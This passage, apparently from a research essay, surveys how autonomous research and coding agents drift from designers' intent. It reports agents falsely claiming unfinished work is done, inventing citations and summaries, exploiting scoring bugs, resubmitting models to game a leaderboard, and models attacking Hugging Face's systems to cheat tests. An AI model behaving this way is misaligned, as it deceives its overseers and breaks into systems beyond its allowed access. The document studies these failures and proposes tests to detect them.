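But an agent's inability to do the work explains only why it is missing, not why the agent reports it as done. None of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the scientist's standard, yet 11 passed the integrity check. Agents also don't seem to be short of time or hardware. Kimi Code spent about four hours on each paper, compared with 13 for Claude Code. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of Codex's projects on faster hardware, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

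Agents could be imitating research papers instead of doing the research. Kimi Code's papers were the shortest and had the fewest figures, but they had the most equations and theorems, which are much easier to write than experiments are to run. False references also suggest imitation, since a made-up citation looks just like a real one. One scientist complained that an agent's paper summarized earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new work, as we would expect if the agent were copying a standard section without understanding its purpose.

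Imitation of papers can't be the whole explanation, because coding agents make similar claims when they aren't writing papers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69 percent of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent reported that all its tasks were complete after two tests passed, although its code skipped a required step for some database tables. The agent may have been imitating how programmers announce finished work, or training may have rewarded reports of success, and it is very hard to tell which from the outside.

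The most likely explanation is that an agent falls short because the task is too hard or because it checks its work badly, and then reports success anyway out of habit, wherever that habit comes from. Deliberate pursuit of a score probably explains some cases, but the published evidence doesn't show how many.

Controlled experiments could help show whether an agent misreports because it is trying to satisfy a grader, because it is imitating papers, or because it can't do the work. Researchers could give the same agent the same project and tell it either that a grader will inspect its files or that the grader will read only the paper. If the agent is trying to satisfy the grader, it should misreport less when it expects an inspection. Researchers could also replace the written paper with a table that a program fills in from the logs. An agent that was only imitating papers should then have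 little left to misreport, whereas one pursuing a score might start to interfere with the logs. To test whether inability is the cause, they could make the project easier in small steps and see whether the false claims disappear as soon as the agent can do the work.

An easier test could use existing data. An agent trying to look good should make errors that favour its own method, whereas careless errors should go in both directions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues have published labels for the 47 misattributed numbers. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the agent's case, about 24 should help, and more than 30 would be hard to explain by chance. The real threshold would be somewhat higher because several of the numbers come from the same papers, and some errors may neither help nor hurt.

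## What do these cases predict for autonomous research agents?

The history from AM to the research agents of 2026 suggests an argument about any agent that chooses its own problems:

1. The agent can't pursue every problem, so it needs a score to choose between them.
2. The score is an imperfect measure of what the designers want.
3. A stronger search finds more of the score's errors.
4. The results of earlier choices influence later ones.
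5. Therefore, the agent's effort drifts from the designers' intent unless something outside the loop corrects it.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the four premises. If a score's errors are small, a stronger search can find both more of those errors and better problems. The argument describes a tendency whose strength depends on how much extra score an agent can get from bad problems. We can't tell from the published cases how often this tendency prevails. For example, curiosity-driven agents fit the argument's description, but with the right features they beat random play in three quarters of the Atari games that Burda and colleagues tried.

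### Scores and feedback loops

An agent needs some way to rank problems, even if it only picks its favourite from a list. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider whether a community of agents could do without a score by reacting to one another's work. They conclude that this only divides the job of scoring among the agents, because each still has to judge in advance which work is promising. For an agent to drift, its choices must also respond to how its earlier work scored, so a fixed preference is not enough.

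The claim that scores are imperfect has the most support, since every interestingness measure researchers have examined closely has had flaws. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out three obstacles to having a system learn an accurate score from experience instead. The problems worth studying change as the system learns. Finding out how much the system could learn from one problem may take a whole training run. When a system improves after training on thousands of examples, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

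A recent case shows how feedback can spread an error. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on this reward mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models. These models weren't choosing research problems, but the error passed from one generation to the next as it would through a discovery system's stored results.

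### Do more capable models exploit their scores more?

AM was guided by an imperfect score and built on its own results, but it ran out of discoveries before it could exploit the score much. A more capable system could search for longer and find exploits that AM could not. It might also understand its designers better and leave the exploits alone.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, models had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of the tasks was empty. The models knew that the evaluation only checked for an answer in the right format, and some invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

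The researchers compared four pairs of open models, each made up of an original model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The further-trained versions exploited the settings 32 to 170 percent more often. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the original models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. Letting the same model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

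Comparisons across a wider range of models give conflicting results on whether more capable models exploit more. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor found they did, except among GPT models. They also did on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but on another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models exploited less. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also train their models differently and some try harder to remove the behaviour.

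Task difficulty also seems to affect whether models exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, and Rogero highlights the finding that models which behave well on the standard tasks may exploit the harder versions. This would be a problem for research agents, since research consists largely of tasks at the edge of what an agent can do.

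The evidence is clearer that exploits become more sophisticated as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Such an attack takes considerable skill. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* predicts that difficult exploits will become more frequent once models can carry them out, but leaves open what would happen if models improved further. Stronger systems can therefore find more of the errors in a score, but it is not settled whether they choose to exploit them more often.

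### What the finite-evaluation theory proves

The most general theoretical support comes from the model by Wang and Huang, in which an agent acts as if each quality of its work had a certain weight:

weight of a measured quality = λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true importance

weight of an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ) × true importance

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the score, rather than the designers' goal, drives the agent. The main theorem assumes that work has at least two qualities, that the evaluator measures only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluator, that effort is limited, and that effort has diminishing returns for each quality.

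Suppose a mathematical agent divides its effort between the correctness and the depth of its theorems. The two are equally important, but the score rewards only correctness, with a reward equal to its importance. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal is an equal split. With λ = 0.5, the agent gives correctness a weight of 1 and depth a weight of 0.5, so it puts 80 percent of its effort into correctness, and the total value is 5 percent below the ideal. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99 percent into correctness, and the total value is 23 percent below the ideal.

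The theorem therefore proves that some value is lost, but the loss may be small. Wang and Huang acknowledge that it shrinks if work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as careful checking might improve both correctness and depth. The theorem covers only a single period, with no feedback between projects, so it supports the premise that imperfect scores misdirect effort but doesn't prove that the misdirection grows.

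A further theorem, about agents that use tools, also assumes that the tools interact. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate (whether the agent used it properly), and so does each interacting pair (whether the agent passed the right output from one to the other). The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities the evaluator covers falls towards zero.

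Wang and Huang's main theorem shows that a loss exists, but not that it rises as coverage falls, so it doesn't support their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit as tools are added. The table extends the example above, assuming that λ = 0.5, all qualities are equally important, a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, and there are 1.5 checks per tool.

| Tools | Qualities | Share the evaluator covers | Value lost if the reward per check stays the same | Value lost if the total reward keeps pace with the number of qualities |
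|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 79% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 196 | 31% | 5.7% | 20% |
| 1,500 | 226,350 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the reward per check stays the same, the loss eventually falls, because a score that covers almost nothing has little influence and the agent mostly follows the designers' goal. If the designers instead keep increasing the reward for the few qualities they can check, the agent eventually neglects nearly everything else. Wang and Huang's assumptions don't determine which outcome occurs. The second case may be closer to how companies train agents, but the proof doesn't establish that.

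They also reply to the objection that one judge could assess an agent's work as a whole, arguing that a single number lets the agent improve in only one direction and leaves all other qualities uncontrolled. But one number can depend on every quality at once. If a judge's score exactly matched the true value of the work, maximizing the score would do no harm. The judge's accuracy is therefore what matters, and for research proposals that is an empirical question.

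Wang and Huang also make two conjectures that go beyond their theorems. One is that above some level of capability, an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The other is that designers may then get less value from a more capable agent than from a weaker one. Both require the extra assumption that evaluation covers no more of an agent's work as the agent gets better. Wang and Huang call this assumption plausible but not undeniable, and they have not completed the proofs. An agent's access matters as well as its capability. Eurisko's H59 had almost no ability to plan, but it falsified its credit because it had access to the records.

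### Reasons the old cases might not apply

AM could tell an important theorem from a dull one only by its numerical scores, whereas language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people value. This should make a model's errors less frequent and less absurd than a formula's, and so slow any drift.

But a model can recognize what people want and still do something else. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they showed awareness that users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Rogero reprints one of METR's tests, in which a model exploited the task in 80 percent of runs, and in 95 percent when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. In Wang and Huang's terms, knowing the goal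 does not by itself reduce λ. These models were working on set tasks, where the user's wishes were fairly clear. An agent that has to choose a topic also needs good taste, and in the TASTE test most models did little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals.

Mathematics seems safer because a program like Lean can check a proof completely, which rules out many loopholes. Wang and Huang say that their model may not apply where formal verification covers every relevant quality. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is important. The conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' long self-play run produced many true theorems with strings of pointless alternatives. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for explanations of how someone could have thought of an idea. He concedes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that the quality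 of an explanation is not a yes-or-no matter, and that there "will never be Lean for motivated explanations".

A more practical objection is that people still choose most of the problems. If so, for most current research agents, the argument applies mainly to the subgoals they set within a project. But the division of labour is changing. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that algorithms had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention.

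Human researchers may also start choosing different problems. According to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration fear that AI will encourage researchers to follow fashion and pick problems that suit the new tools while neglecting others. That would resemble score mismatch across a whole field, even without an autonomous agent.

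Finally, a departure from the designers' intent can be valuable. Eurisko's attempts to speed up its own code exposed a bug in Lisp, and scientists have often found something better than what they were looking for. An agent that never strayed from its instructions would miss such finds. But somebody has to recognize that an unexpected result is useful, and the score that led to it isn't an independent test of that. The chance of such finds therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent unreviewed, though it is a good reason to review odd results before discarding them.

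### When people set the target

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a research goal but let them choose the method. The project covered ten faults in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

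The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each fault and kept another hidden. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the visible benchmarks, so a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitor compared the code with a description that the agent had to write before seeing any results.

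The best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

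One study with a fixed target gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the target was to match a model trained on correct labels, and the agents closed 97 percent of the gap on a chat dataset for about $18,000. Agents can therefore choose productive research directions without human guidance, at least when people have defined success and a computer can measure it.

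Even so, agents sometimes exploited the score's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The rate is low, but it matters more in a long project. If an agent made 100 independent decisions with a 2.4 percent chance of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once in about 91 percent of projects.

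The winning methods also reduced the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Every method still passed the check for this, which used only 200 examples and so could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. Wang and Huang's theory would predict such a decline in a quality that matters to the designers but barely affects the score.

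Giving the agents a broad target seems to have helped, since the improvement did not carry over to other tests when agents optimized a single benchmark. The methods also became more complex during every run, though among methods from the same stage, more complex ones had little or no advantage. Without the fixed benchmarks, this trend might have developed into the kind of artificial complexity that appeared in self-play. The study didn't test this, because nobody ran the same agents with a free choice of target.

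Mathematics is a much more dramatic example of success with targets set by people. By September 2026, models could solve major open problems in many fields. But mathematicians had chosen these problems, often decades earlier, and had already built the theory around them. The solutions are excellent evidence that AI can do difficult research, but not that it can decide which research is worth doing.

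A target that humans choose can itself be a proxy. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made this argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. According to Joseph Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve such problems, but they call doing so "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it nearly always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems may grow faster than understanding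 does.

Other mathematicians dispute the premise. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priority. He doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its attitude is wrong. If mathematicians do differ in this way, they have no single intent from which AI mathematics could drift.

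In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that people already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so verified machine proofs add to what they can use. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded producing papers. He also thinks it naive to expect companies to share mathematicians' aims. By this account, the companies' systems have not drifted, because they are doing what their designers wanted.

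A research agent can learn a proxy for a problem's value from its developers. If they reward it for solving famous problems and later ask it to choose its own, it may look for problems that resemble famous ones, whether or not solving them would teach anyone anything.

### Predictions that could fail

The argument is useful only if some result would count against it. Each prediction in the table depends on a condition, and researchers could test all five with existing agents. "Independent ratings" are those by experts who don't see the agent's scores and whose opinions don't influence the run.

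| If... | then... | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| an agent chooses its own problems for hundreds of rounds, builds on its own results and has only its own score as a guide | its scores will rise or stay high while independent ratings of its problems fall | in several such runs, independent ratings keep rising along with the scores |
| an identical agent also gets regular corrections from people or from a fixed outside test | it will stay closer to its designers' intent than the uncorrected agent | both agents shift by about the same amount, or neither shifts |
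| designers let an agent consider many more candidates for each choice but keep the same score | the gap between the winners' scores and their independent ratings will widen | the gap stays the same or shrinks as the search grows |
| a mathematical agent earns reward only for new theorems with machine-checked proofs | nearly all its theorems will be true, but the share that mathematicians want to use will fall | mathematicians want to use as large a share of its late theorems as of its early ones |
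| designers give an agent more tools without adding checks on how it combines them | qualities that the score doesn't measure will get worse | those qualities stay the same or improve as the number of tools grows |
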